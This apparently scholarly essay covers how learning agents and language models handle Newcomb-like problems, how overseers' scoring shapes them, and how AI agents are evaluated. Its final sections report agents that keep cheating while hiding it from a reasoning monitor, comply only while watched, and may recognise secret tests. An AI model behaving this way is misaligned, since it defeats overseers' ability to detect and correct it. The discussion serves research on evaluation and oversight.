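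A program that improves one act at a time ends up with the best policy for picking mushrooms. In Newcomb's problem, however, the program's policy also affects what is in the box.

### An agent that takes one box with probability p

Suppose a program plays Newcomb's problem many times and takes one box with probability p. Before each round, the predictor runs a copy of the program once, and she fills the opaque box if the copy takes one box. She can't foresee the program's own random draw, so the box is full with probability p whichever act the program then picks. The average rewards are

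Q(one box) = p · $1,000,000

Q(both boxes) = p · $1,000,000 + $1,000

V(p) = p · Q(one box) + (1 − p) · Q(both boxes) = $1,000 + p · $999,000

where V(p) is the average over all rounds.

| p | Rounds with one box | Rounds with both boxes | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $900,000 | $901,000 | $900,100 |
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 | $500,500 |
| 0.1 | $100,000 | $101,000 | $100,900 |

Both boxes bring $1,000 more in every row, yet the program earns more overall the more often it takes one.

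A program that compares the two acts, with accurate estimates, will shift towards taking both boxes. As p falls, both estimates fall too, but two-boxing stays $1,000 ahead, so the drift continues until the program earns $1,000 a round. Softmax learners show this clearly. They choose at random but favour acts with higher estimates, and a setting called the temperature, T, controls how strongly. Here a softmax learner with accurate estimates takes one box with probability

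p = 1 / (1 + e^($1,000/T))

At a temperature of $1,000, the program takes one box 27 per cent of the time and averages about $270,000. At $500 it averages about $120,000, and at $200 about $7,700. Each reduction lowers its average winnings, although developers normally lower the temperature during training so that a program makes better use of what it has learned.

The drift could take a very long time with these payoffs. When p is a half, the program would have to try each act about 250,000 times before the random error in its average payoff fell to $1,000.

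Suppose the developers create many programs with different values of p, let each play against a predictor that copies it, and keep the one that earns the most. A program with p = 0.9 averages $900,100, while one with p = 1 gets $1,000,000 every time, so they keep the program that always takes one box. Like Greene's experiment on decision theories, this method varies the whole agent instead of the act.

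Selection favours one-boxing only if the predictor studies each program separately. If she knows only the population's average probability of one-boxing and fills each program's box with that probability, all the programs have the same chance of a million. Those that take both boxes earn $1,000 more on average than the rest, so selection gradually removes the one-boxers until no program gets a million.

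Policy-gradient methods, which developers often use to train language models, can miss the best policy even though they adjust the probabilities of acts directly. The standard formula estimates how V changes with p from the rewards that follow each act, and it assumes that the program's surroundings do not depend on p. In this game it gives Q(one box) − Q(both boxes) = −$1,000, so training lowers p. The true slope is +$999,000. The formula omits $1,000,000 because it ignores the fact that a higher p makes a full box more likely. A developer who knew about the predictor's copy could correct the formula by treating the copy's choice as a second choice by the same program and giving both choices credit for the reward.

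The agent's beliefs about where it is could have a similar effect. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, start from the idea that an agent facing the boxes should perhaps give some probability to being the predictor's simulation. If it is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to fill the box, so even CDT might favour one-boxing. Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to be the simulation or the original, and wants the original to be rich. Taking one box then gains $500,000 on average and loses $500. The argument would not apply to an agent that cares only about money it collects itself, or to one whose predictor uses a brain scan and no simulation.

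### Learning experiments

An early experiment seemed to show that ordinary learning programs favour the equivalent of taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016) imagined an underwater robot that must decide whether to help a partner repair two leaking oil wells (*Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*).

| | Partner repairs | Partner does not repair |
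|---|---|---|
| Robot repairs | −2,000 | −4,000 |
| Robot does not repair | −1,000 | −3,000 |

Not repairing saves the robot 1,000 whatever its partner does. But in the Newcomb version of the experiment, the partner's behaviour matched the robot's with a fixed probability, which Meyer and colleagues varied. They ran two basic learners for 10,000 rounds and averaged the results of 50 runs. One learner used an update like the one above, and the other averaged its past payoffs. Both learned not to repair when the probability of a match was low and to repair when it was high. The switch came near 0.75, where both acts cost 2,500 on average and the first learner chose more or less at random.

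These learners differ from the softmax learner because of how the experiment produced the predictions. The partner matched the act the robot actually took, even when the robot was only exploring. When the robot tried repairing, its partner usually repaired too, so the robot's average payoff for each act approached the figure that EDT's formula gives. The robot only needed to average its payoffs, without reasoning like a follower of EDT or representing a predictor.

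In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied learners in environments that respond to the policy itself, as in the game with p. They consider this more realistic for AI, because a program can draw random numbers that nobody foresees, while someone with its source code can still work out how likely it is to choose each act. In their everyday example, a self-driving car switches at random between careful and aggressive driving from day to day. Other drivers treat it the same on both kinds of day, and careful driving will probably look better. But once people know that such cars are always careful, some will cut them off, and journeys will take much longer.

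Bell and colleagues studied programs that keep exploring and increasingly pick the act with the highest estimated reward, and whose estimates become accurate if the policy settles down. They proved that such a program can settle only on a ratifiable policy, meaning one where every act the policy ever picks has the highest expected reward given that the program has that policy. If another act were better, the program would eventually discover this by exploring and move away from the policy.

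In one version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box holds 10 or nothing and the transparent box holds 5. Always taking both boxes is the only ratifiable policy. It earns 5 a round, while always taking only the opaque box would earn 10. A program that stops exploring can also get stuck taking only the opaque box, because it never learns that taking both would earn more.

The theorem does not guarantee that a program will settle. Suppose a program in this game picks the act with the better past average, apart from rare exploration, and has been taking one box for a long time. That act's average is close to 10. When the program occasionally tries both boxes, it gets 15, so the average for two-boxing rises. Once that average passes 10, the program switches to two-boxing. The predictor now expects this, so the program gets only 5 a round, and it returns to one box when the two-boxing average falls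 back below 10. This cycle can repeat indefinitely, with the program taking one box nearly all the time. Bell and colleagues' results on long-run frequencies allow this outcome. The program earns almost as much as a committed one-boxer but has never learned that its policy affects what is in the box.

Ratifiable policies are sometimes the best available. In one version of Death in Damascus, the man gets 10 for surviving, 5 for dying in Aleppo and 0 for dying in Damascus, and Death chooses each city with the same probability as the man. The only ratifiable policy, going to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, also has the highest expected reward. In simulations with at least 20,000 runs per setting, softmax learners reliably found this policy as long as the temperature fell slowly enough.

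They can also be second-best when causal and evidential reasoning about a box don't conflict. Suppose two copies of a program each choose a or b. Each gets 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and nothing if they differ. A program that always chooses b has no reason to try a, because its copy would still choose b and it would get nothing. It can therefore settle on b and earn half of what it could.

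Bell and colleagues note that earlier work reached more favourable results with learners that assign values to whole policies. These learners typically converge on the policy with the highest evidential expected utility. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that also compares whole policies. It uses infra-Bayesianism, a decision theory for agents that can't assign probabilities to every possibility. The agent keeps a set of possible environments without assigning them probabilities, and picks the policy whose worst result across the set is best.

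In their Newcomb experiment, the transparent box always held $1 and the opaque box $10 or nothing. The predictor read the agent's policy with an accuracy c, which ranged from 0.5 (pure chance) to 1 (perfect). If the agent's probability of taking one box is p, the average reward is

V(p) = $10 · [p · (2c − 1) + (1 − c)] + $1 · (1 − p)

The bracket is the probability that the predictor expects one-boxing. Raising p from 0 to 1 changes the average by $10 · (2c − 1) − $1, which is positive when the predictor's accuracy, c, is above 0.55. The agent took one box above this accuracy and both boxes below it, and earned the best possible average over 1,000 episodes.

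Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn in this test. The result shows that an agent that compares policies and knows the rules will take one box when it should, but not that training would produce such an agent. They also say their agent picks the right option for the right reason, whereas EDT does so without a correct model of what causes what. The agent's choices can't show this, because an agent following EDT would have made the same ones.

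### Whose decision theory the score reflects

In all these experiments the reward was the payoff itself, but often a person or another program judges what an agent did and then supplies the reward. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, studied agents that try to get the highest score from such an overseer. The overseer uses one decision theory to calculate how good an act was, and the agent uses another to decide which act will score best. Oesterheld showed that the overseer's theory determines the agent's choice if the overseer scores the act without seeing its result, and that the agent's own theory determines it if the overseer sees the result.

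Suppose that the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time and that the overseer sees only which boxes the agent took. If she uses EDT's formula, she scores taking one box at 900,000 and taking both at 101,000. If she uses CDT's formula and initially thinks the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty, she scores taking one box at 500,000 and taking both at 501,000. An agent that wants a high score will therefore take one box in the first case and both in the second. This is true whether the agent itself follows CDT or EDT, because its act causes the score.

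Now suppose the overseer waits until she can count the money. Her score is then the amount she counts, whichever formula she uses. The agent therefore takes one box if it follows EDT and both boxes if it follows CDT.

An overseer who believes in causal decision theory (CDT) and sees only the agent's act still accepts that an agent who took one box has probably won $1 million. Her most accurate estimate of its winnings is therefore $900,000. But if she rewards the agent according to that estimate, she will teach it to take one box, which she considers irrational. To teach it to take both boxes, she has to give scores she knows are poor estimates of what it won.

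Oesterheld assumed that the agent already understood its situation and did not model training. His distinction between scoring the act and scoring the money still matters for a learner. An overseer who sees only the act and always applies the same formula with the same probabilities gives each act a fixed score. Learning is then as simple as choosing between two slot machines, and a program that tries both acts often enough will learn the one the overseer prefers. If she instead scores by the money the agent receives, what the program learns depends on how the predictor works and on whether training compares acts or policies.

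Developers who want an overseer's judgement to prevail should therefore have her score each act before she sees its result. Oesterheld notes that such scores are less accurate and may slow down learning. If the overseer instead bases her scores on both the act and some evidence of its result, developers would have to make sure that her decision theory matches the agent's.

### Language models in the prisoner's dilemma

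When people rate a language model's answer to a question about Newcomb's problem, they usually see only the answer, because the problem is hypothetical and there is no payoff to observe. Oesterheld's result suggests that the raters' own opinions about decision theory could then shape the model's. Language models also learn from large amounts of text, including arguments for each side.

More capable models seem to lean towards EDT. Oesterheld and several co-authors first found this trend using a dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems, which they released in 2024. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic found it again in its 2026 evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7. Models that differ in capability usually also differ in their training text and raters, and any of these differences could explain the correlation, so it doesn't establish that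 better reasoning favors EDT. Models may also act differently from how they answer questions about decision theory.

Kundu and colleagues put nine language models in a prisoner's dilemma and told each one how similar it was to the other player, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten. They collected ten answers for each setting. When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time.

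Six models (Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B) always defected at 0 per cent similarity and always cooperated at 100 per cent. They reached full cooperation between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level, even when its opponent was supposedly identical. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80 per cent similarity, in seven out of ten answers, but its cooperation fell back to zero at higher levels. GPT-4o chose fairly randomly throughout and became only slightly more cooperative as similarity rose.

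Kundu and colleagues had another language model search the written reasoning for 17 justifications. All the models cited their own payoff as important and rarely mentioned the two players' combined payoff. As the score rose, the reasoning more often included the argument that similar players will reach the same conclusion, in up to 96 per cent of cases. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player's choice as something it couldn't affect, as CDT does. The cooperation therefore doesn't seem to come from kindness, though written reasoning may not accurately describe how a model reached its answer.

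Two models that follow the same decision theory could also respond quite differently to the same similarity score if they interpret it differently. Several models treated 80 per cent similarity as an 80 per cent probability that the other player would make the same choice. For the remaining 20 per cent, they usually assumed that the other player would defect, but a few answers assumed the opposite of the model's own choice. In the twin prisoner's dilemma with million-dollar prizes, a player using EDT's formula should cooperate whenever similarity exceeds 0.1 per cent if it assumes defection, but only above 50.05 per cent if it assumes the opposite choice.

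Other results suggest that some of the cooperation had little to do with careful reasoning about correlation. Models cooperated less when Kundu and colleagues described the score as a measure of difference instead of similarity. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when they learned only that a score existed but was unavailable. Gemini and Claude responded to scores that were random noise. Kundu and colleagues also cite separate work in which models cooperated when they expected the other player to reason as they did, and not simply because it was the same model. FDT counts this kind of connection, but EDT would count it too, as evidence about the other player's choice.

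### Three things to evaluate

People often confuse three questions about a learned agent: which act is best in a given situation, which policy is best when others can read it, and which agent is best to build.

In the game with the copying predictor, a causalist can think that taking both boxes is the best act and that always taking one box is the best policy, just as someone who accepts R_CDT can approve of building agents that take one box.

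An agent has features that its policy leaves out, so the agent with the best policy is not always the best one to build. Suppose two programs always take one box, one immediately and the other after an hour of calculation. A predictor who has only a minute to run a copy can predict the first program but not the second, so only the first gets the million. Bell and colleagues suggest that predictability may also matter for self-driving cars, since human drivers can better anticipate a car with a simple policy. Builders also have to consider how much computation an agent needs and whether their training method can produce it.

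In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argue that theorists do not yet know how to describe good reasoning for an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. Such an agent is smaller than its surroundings, which may contain copies of it. The possibility of copies leads to the question Kollin raised about the twins, which is what counts as one agent.

Their simplest example involves no copies. A program can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it should obviously take the $10. It looks for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Suppose it proved that taking the $5 brings $5 and taking the $10 brings nothing. It would then take the $5, which would make both halves of the statement true. The first half would be true because the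 program gets $5, and the second because in logic an "if" statement counts as true when its first part is false, and the program does not take the $10. Löb's theorem shows that this circular reasoning yields an actual proof. Given enough time, the program finds it and takes the $5.

More thought or experience would not correct this mistake, because a program that never takes the $10 gets no evidence about what would happen if it did. A learner that stops exploring has the same problem. Someone who looked only at the best policy would miss the problem in both cases.

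### What a good record reveals about the procedure

A high average reward shows that an agent's actions worked well in the situations it often met. It is much weaker evidence of how the agent chose them. A program that reliably takes one box in Newcomb's problem and gets the million could have come to do so in several ways, and its response to a change in circumstances would depend on which one.

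| How the program came to take one box | What could make it take both |
|---|---|
| It averaged its payoffs while predictions matched its acts | The predictor starts copying its policy instead |
| It stopped exploring before it had tried both boxes | It starts exploring again |
| An overseer scored its acts by EDT's formula | Training continues under an overseer who uses CDT's |
| It compares whole policies | It learns that the predictor does no better than chance |

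Nobody could distinguish these programs using only their winnings so far, but someone who knew how each was trained, or who could test each under changed conditions, might be able to tell which was which.

*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) proposes that even a highly successful agent could keep a decision-making flaw that causes obvious mistakes in unusual situations but hardly affects its ordinary performance. An example would be an agent that follows CDT and buys boxes from a good predictor at an expected loss. If such a flaw costs an agent $1,000 once in a million tasks, it lowers the average by a tenth of a cent per task, an effect probably too small for training to correct. Someone who knew about the flaw could still exploit it repeatedly. Casper offers this as a hypothesis, not an experimental finding, but the arithmetic makes it plausible.

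An agent's record also depends on the mix of situations it faced. In a second experiment by Aryal and colleagues, one of two options usually gave a higher reward, but in risky worlds it occasionally caused a loss of 1,000. When 99 per cent of worlds were risky, their cautious agent had a median loss of 9.6 relative to the best possible policy, while an ordinary agent that wrongly assumed only 1 per cent were risky lost about 610. When only 1 per cent were risky, the cautious agent lost 39.6 and the ordinary one 0.4, although each followed the same procedure as before.

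In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) propose testing agents in many environments that can simulate the agent and respond to what it would have done. They argue that an agent usually has to pay attention to whatever determines its rewards, so one that does well on average across such environments must be able to reflect on its own behaviour. They would use its average score to estimate that ability. A high score would make it unlikely that the agent had merely learned a lucky habit. But agents that follow EDT and agents that follow FDT can both take their own behaviour into account, so telling them apart would require cases where the two theories disagree, such as the investor who receives a letter about a scandal.

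## Scoring AI agents by their decisions or by their results (2022 to 2026)

People who mean to judge a decision are often swayed by how it turned out. Baron and Hershey (1988) tested this in five experiments in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*. In the first, 20 students rated medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (inexcusable), with instructions to rate the quality of the thinking. In one case, a man of 55 has chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from it. His doctor decides to go ahead. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average if they read that the operation succeeded and −0.05 if they read that the man died.

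A student might suspect that the doctor knew more than the description said. Baron and Hershey therefore also used bets on a fair roulette wheel, where no one could know more than the stated odds. A man could take $200 or an 80 per cent chance of $300. On a scale from 30 to −30, students rated the decision to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The result of the gamble affected their ratings even when he had turned it down. They rated taking the $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

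In the last experiment, the lucky person also reasoned worse. Each student imagined that a classmate was choosing between two decks of cards for both of them, and that a red card would win them $20 each. One was an ordinary deck, half red, and nobody knew the mix in the other. In one version, the classmate drew from the unknown deck, put the card back and then drew from the ordinary deck. Switching makes sense after a black card but less sense after a red one, which is evidence that the unknown deck has plenty of reds. Among students who read that he won both times, 13 became more willing to let him choose for them again and 1 became less willing. Among those who read that he lost both times, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

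Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people online. Each person read only one version, so nobody could compare the two. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a death. The small minority who said that outcomes should not count (44 participants) also gave higher ratings after a success (1.71) than after a death (0.96). Most participants thought outcomes should count, whereas seven of the eight students whom Baron and Hershey asked had said they should not. Many people who judge decisions by their outcomes may therefore be applying a standard they accept, rather than failing to follow their own. But participants gave their opinion after rating the decision, so some may have been defending their ratings.

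Baron and Hershey agree that a result can be good evidence about a decision when the judge doesn't know what the decider knew. For example, it is reasonable to suspect after a space shuttle accident that someone chose badly. Evaluators of AI agents are often in this position, because they can see whether an agent finished its task but not what it took into account.

### Scoring every decision in a game

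In simple games with hidden cards, researchers can calculate how good a move was given what the player knew. Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) did this in *Instrumenting Failure* for three small language models, versions of Qwen, OLMo and Mistral with 12 to 14 billion parameters. They didn't want to rely on win rate alone, because a player who decides badly still wins some hands. The models played two simple forms of poker, a bidding game, a dice game with bluffing and a board game with hidden stones, making about 1.2 million decisions in the main runs.

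Kingston and colleagues use an equilibrium as their benchmark, meaning a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. The algorithm CFR+ finds one approximately by playing against itself many times and shifting towards moves that would have done better. In these games, a perfect opponent could gain at most 0.013 per cent of the largest payoff against the strategies CFR+ finds. Five of the eight properties they score depend on this benchmark. For the other three, invariance, adaptivity and payoff sensitivity, they compare the model with itself.

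| Property | What the researchers check |
|---|---|
| Invariance | Whether the model plays the same way when the moves have different labels |
| Adaptivity | Whether it plays better against an opponent over many hands |
| Randomisation | How much its moves cost it, compared with random play |
| Payoff sensitivity | Whether it plays the same way when every payoff is rescaled |
| Calibration | Whether its stated probabilities are more accurate than treating all possibilities as equally likely |
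| Sequential rationality | How close it stays to the benchmark in positions that good play almost never reaches |
| Belief | How far its stated belief is from the benchmark's, and whether its move is the best one given what it stated |
| Value of information | Whether it seeks information that is worth the cost |

For the belief scores, a separate prompt at each decision asks the model how likely each of the opponent's possible hands is. In Kuhn poker, the simplest of the games, for example, each player puts in one chip and gets one card from a jack, a queen and a king. Suppose the model holds the queen, and the opponent moves first and bets another chip. In equilibrium, the opponent bets with a king three times as often as he bluffs with a jack, so the benchmark belief is a 75 per cent chance that he holds the king.

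If the model states 50 per cent, its error is 0.25, the amount of probability it would have to move. Given its stated belief, it should call the bet, because calling breaks even on average and folding loses one chip. Folding would be inconsistent with that belief, but it wouldn't be a mistake by the benchmark, because at 75 per cent calling also loses one chip on average.

On average, the models' stated beliefs were between 0.25 and 0.29 away from the benchmark. Treating every possibility as equally likely would have given an error of about 0.35. The models would have been closer if they had kept the starting probabilities whatever the opponent did, which would have given an error of about 0.2. In the match-ups where a model mostly varied its moves with the situation, Qwen's moves fitted its stated beliefs 19 percentage points more often than random moves would have, Mistral's 17 points more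 often, and OLMo's 4 points less often.

In Kuhn poker, if OLMo had the same seat and the same options, it made the same move whatever card it held. Even so, 83 per cent of its moves were practically as good as the best available, and that figure alone would not show that the model was ignoring its card.

The details depend heavily on the set-up. At first the models always gave their most likely reply. When Kingston and colleagues allowed slight randomness, the number of match-ups in which a model never varied its move fell from 16 to 5 out of 46, although the belief scores hardly changed. With an earlier wording of the prompts, OLMo varied its moves in Kuhn poker. Some mismatches may also come from differences in wording, because the prompt about beliefs described an opponent whom nobody can exploit, while the prompt about moves described no opponent.

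Scoring decisions also requires an assumption about the opponent. One of the four opponents in the study always bets, so his bet reveals nothing about his card, and a model holding the queen is right to estimate its chance of winning at 50 per cent. The benchmark marks this estimate as wrong by 0.25 because its scoring is based on an equilibrium opponent. Kingston and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Scoring by results would correct the error, because calling this opponent saves a chip on average compared with folding.

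### Rewarding steps or answers

Developers face a similar choice when they train a model to solve problems. They can reward each correct step or only a correct final answer. A student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets the right answer, 1/4, but the same trick wrongly turns 13/36 into 1/6.

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato and colleagues (2022) at the AI company DeepMind compared rewarding models for correct final answers with rewarding them for correct reasoning steps on school arithmetic problems. Both approaches produced about as many correct answers, but rewarding answers required less human labelling. To reason soundly as well, the models needed feedback on their steps or a learned reward that resembled such feedback. The best methods reduced the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning from 14.0 per cent in earlier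 work to 3.4 per cent.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues (2023), at OpenAI, found that training a model on ratings of individual steps also helped it pick solutions with correct answers. One model wrote many solutions to each of a set of competition problems, and other models picked the most promising one. The model trained on human ratings of each step picked a correct solution for 78 per cent of the problems, compared with 72 per cent for the model trained on final answers.

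Rewards for final answers have since produced some of the largest gains. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained its model R1-Zero with rewards for correct answers and proper formatting, and none for individual steps. The model's accuracy on an American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. DeepSeek had tried rewarding steps but gave it up, because steps are hard to define and check and because a model can learn to exploit an automatic scorer. The 2023 result concerned choosing among finished solutions, so the two findings don't conflict. But DeepSeek's accuracy figure counts only correct answers, so readers can't tell from it how many were reached by invalid steps, such as crossing out the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4.

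Rewarding steps can also teach a model to write steps that merely look good. In *Norms at a Price*, Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026) cite an experiment in which researchers trained an agent against a monitor that read its written reasoning. The agent kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. Step rewards therefore seem most useful where someone can check a step independently, as in a proof. Baron and Hershey's results also suggest having people rate the steps before they learn whether the answer was right.

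### What a success rate can show

Often nobody can calculate the best decision, and evaluators have to rely on success rates. Telling two good agents apart then takes a lot of runs. Suppose that one agent succeeds 90 per cent of the time and another 88 per cent, and that evaluators run each of them n times. If the runs are independent, the standard error of the measured difference, which is the typical size of its random error, is

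√[(0.90 · 0.10 + 0.88 · 0.12) / n] = √(0.1956 / n)

A common rule treats a difference as real if it is at least two standard errors. The true gap of 0.02 reaches that threshold at 1,956 runs of each agent. Even then, the measured gap will fall below the threshold by chance about half the time. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap, evaluators need nearly 4,000 runs of each agent.

Giving both agents the same tasks can greatly reduce the number of tasks needed. If the better agent alone succeeds on 3 per cent of tasks and the worse agent alone succeeds on 1 per cent, about 400 tasks are enough to satisfy the same rule. A judge who can calculate the odds may need only one decision. If an agent picks a plan with an 88 per cent chance of success when one with a 90 per cent chance was available, the judge can identify the mistake before the plan runs.

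Rare failures are harder still. If an agent fails disastrously once in 10,000 runs, the chance that 1,000 independent runs include no such failure is

(1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905

or about nine in ten. Evaluators would need about 30,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one. A company that then deployed the agent a million times could expect about 100.

These calculations assume independent runs, but copies of one model share the same flaws. Let σ² be the variance of the result of one deployment, and let ρ be the correlation between the results of any two. The variance of the average over n deployments is

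Var(X̄ₙ) = (σ² / n) · [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

If ρ is zero, the variance is σ²/n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. If ρ is positive, it never falls below ρσ², however many copies there are.

Suppose a thousand copies of a model work every day. On one day in a hundred, a change to a website they all use makes every copy fail. On other days, each copy succeeds independently with probability 10/11. Each copy then succeeds 90 per cent of the time overall, and the correlation between copies on the same day is 1/11. The daily success rate has a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, about the same as for 11 independent agents, compared with about 1 point for a thousand independent agents.

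Testing on more days would help, because the bad days average out too. But someone who tests all thousand copies on one day has a 99 per cent chance of finding no sign of the shared flaw. Kingston and colleagues had an extreme form of this problem. Two of their games involve no chance, and a model without randomness repeatedly plays nearly the same hand against an opponent who never varies. For this reason, they drew no conclusions from 14 of their 60 match-ups, even though each contained 10,000 hands.

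Correlation doesn't change the expected number of successes, so someone who cares only about that number can ignore correlation when choosing between two agents whose success rates are known. It matters when simultaneous failures do more harm than separate ones, for example if every hospital in a city loses its scheduling assistant on the same morning. An insurer likewise gains little from covering more ships if one storm could sink them all.

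### One reply for everyone who asks

Copies of a model also tend to give similar replies to similar messages, so a developer who shapes one reply is in effect choosing a policy. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* describes the values and behaviour the company wants its Claude models to have. For requests that a few people might misuse, it favours considering which response policy would be best across everyone plausibly sending the message.

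Suppose that 1,000 people send the same question about a household chemical. For 999 of them the answer is worth $10, and the remaining one will use it to do $5,000 of damage. Nobody can tell from the message which person is which. Answering everyone is worth

999 · $10 − $5,000 = $4,990

and refusing everyone is worth nothing, so answering is the better policy. If the damage were $50,000, answering would lose $40,010 and refusing would be better.

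A model that considers only the current reply reaches the same verdicts, because the case meets the same three conditions as the mushroom example. It assigns a probability of 1/1,000 to the person being harmful, so answering is worth 0.999 · $10 − 0.001 · $5,000 = $4.99. With the larger damage, answering loses $40.01. These amounts are the policy's totals divided by 1,000.

The verdicts can differ if people respond to the policy. Suppose the damage is $5,000 per harmful person, and a model known to answer everyone attracts two more harmful people. Answering everyone then loses 3 · $5,000 − $9,990 = $5,010, so refusing everyone is better. But once the model refuses everyone, the extra two stay away, and a single answer looks worth $4.99 again.

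A policy of answering only some messages, chosen at random, does better than either. Let p be the share that the model answers, and suppose that it attracts 2p extra harmful people on average. The total is

V(p) = p · [$9,990 − $5,000 · (1 + 2p)]

Answering a quarter of the messages is worth about $620, but one more answer still looks profitable if the mix of people is held fixed. A model that evaluates each reply separately, with accurate estimates, will therefore keep answering more until p is about a half, where one more answer breaks even and the total is zero. The learners that Bell and colleagues studied can go wrong in the same way.

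The verdicts can also differ if the benefits and harms don't simply add up. Suppose each of the 1,000 people sends ten questions to ten separate copies, which can't tell the harmful person's questions from the rest. Each answer is worth $10 to a harmless person, and the harmful one needs all ten answers to do $50,000 of damage. Answering everything is worth $99,900 − $50,000 = $49,900. But a copy that expects the other nine to answer will calculate that its own answer loses $40.01 on average, since refusing would prevent the whole $50,000 of damage if the person is harmful. If all ten copies reason this way, they refuse everyone and the $49,900 is lost.

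Anthropic thinks that training even a narrow behaviour often affects a model's conduct more widely. This challenges the argument that the best policy consists of the best act in each situation, which assumes that a developer can change one act and leave the rest alone. If Claude learned always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this didn't serve the person, it might come to put protecting itself before meeting people's needs. Scoring only those replies would not show the harm in its other conversations.

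Partly for this reason, Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules. When the company published its constitution in January 2026, a spokesperson said that models need to understand why they should behave in certain ways if they are to cope with new situations (Fortune, 2026). But according to the constitution, firm rules make most sense in some cases, for example when mistakes would have severe consequences or when people could exploit a model that has no firm commitments. The second case has the same structure as the blackmail cases, since people have a reason to keep trying if a clever enough argument might make the model give in.

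### One score for goals and norms

In the chemical example, the damage to the victim is just another amount to subtract. Many people would say that an agent should not weigh some harms against gains in this way, and that it should respect certain norms whatever it could gain by breaking them. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, argue that most AI systems blur the distinction between pursuing goals and respecting norms because a single policy has to cover both. They call this the flattening problem.

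Jahn and colleagues' main example is an AI therapist that has to help its patients and also keep their secrets. Suppose it gets one point for each successful course of treatment and loses five for each breach of confidence. A therapist with 90 successes and no breaches scores 90, and so does one with 95 successes and one breach. Patients would care a great deal about the difference, but the total doesn't show it. They add that when one function has produced both kinds of choice, patients and auditors can't easily find out why it made a particular choice or challenge the norm behind it.

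Evaluators can fix part of this by reporting successes and breaches separately, but what the agent learns is harder to fix. Baum and colleagues argue that training by scores teaches an agent to treat breaking a norm as something it can trade against other gains. If reviewers catch one breach in ten, the five-point penalty lowers the agent's score by an average of half a point per breach, so a breach that secures one more success is worth committing. A larger penalty makes breaches less worthwhile, but the agent still has no reason to keep a secret when it expects nobody to check.

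Baum and colleagues illustrate this with an email agent that must never disclose private messages. It forwards none while someone reviews its traffic, but forwards a few to rescue a stalled negotiation once the review stops. Its record on the reviewed emails matches that of an agent that always keeps messages private, so any training method that uses only scored behaviour must treat the two alike. Secret tests don't solve this problem in principle, because they are also scored and an agent may learn to recognise them.

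Baum and colleagues argue that good behaviour under observation can't establish whether an agent always complies or complies only when observed. They accept that training may produce an agent that always complies, perhaps because that rule is simpler to learn. How much this uncertainty matters depends on whether agents can tell when someone is scoring them. An agent that can't tell a secret test from ordinary work, and that expects tests often enough, has to comply everywhere to pass. Baum and colleagues think that more capable models are better at telling the difference, so they would rather build systems in which the agent is unable to break the norm.
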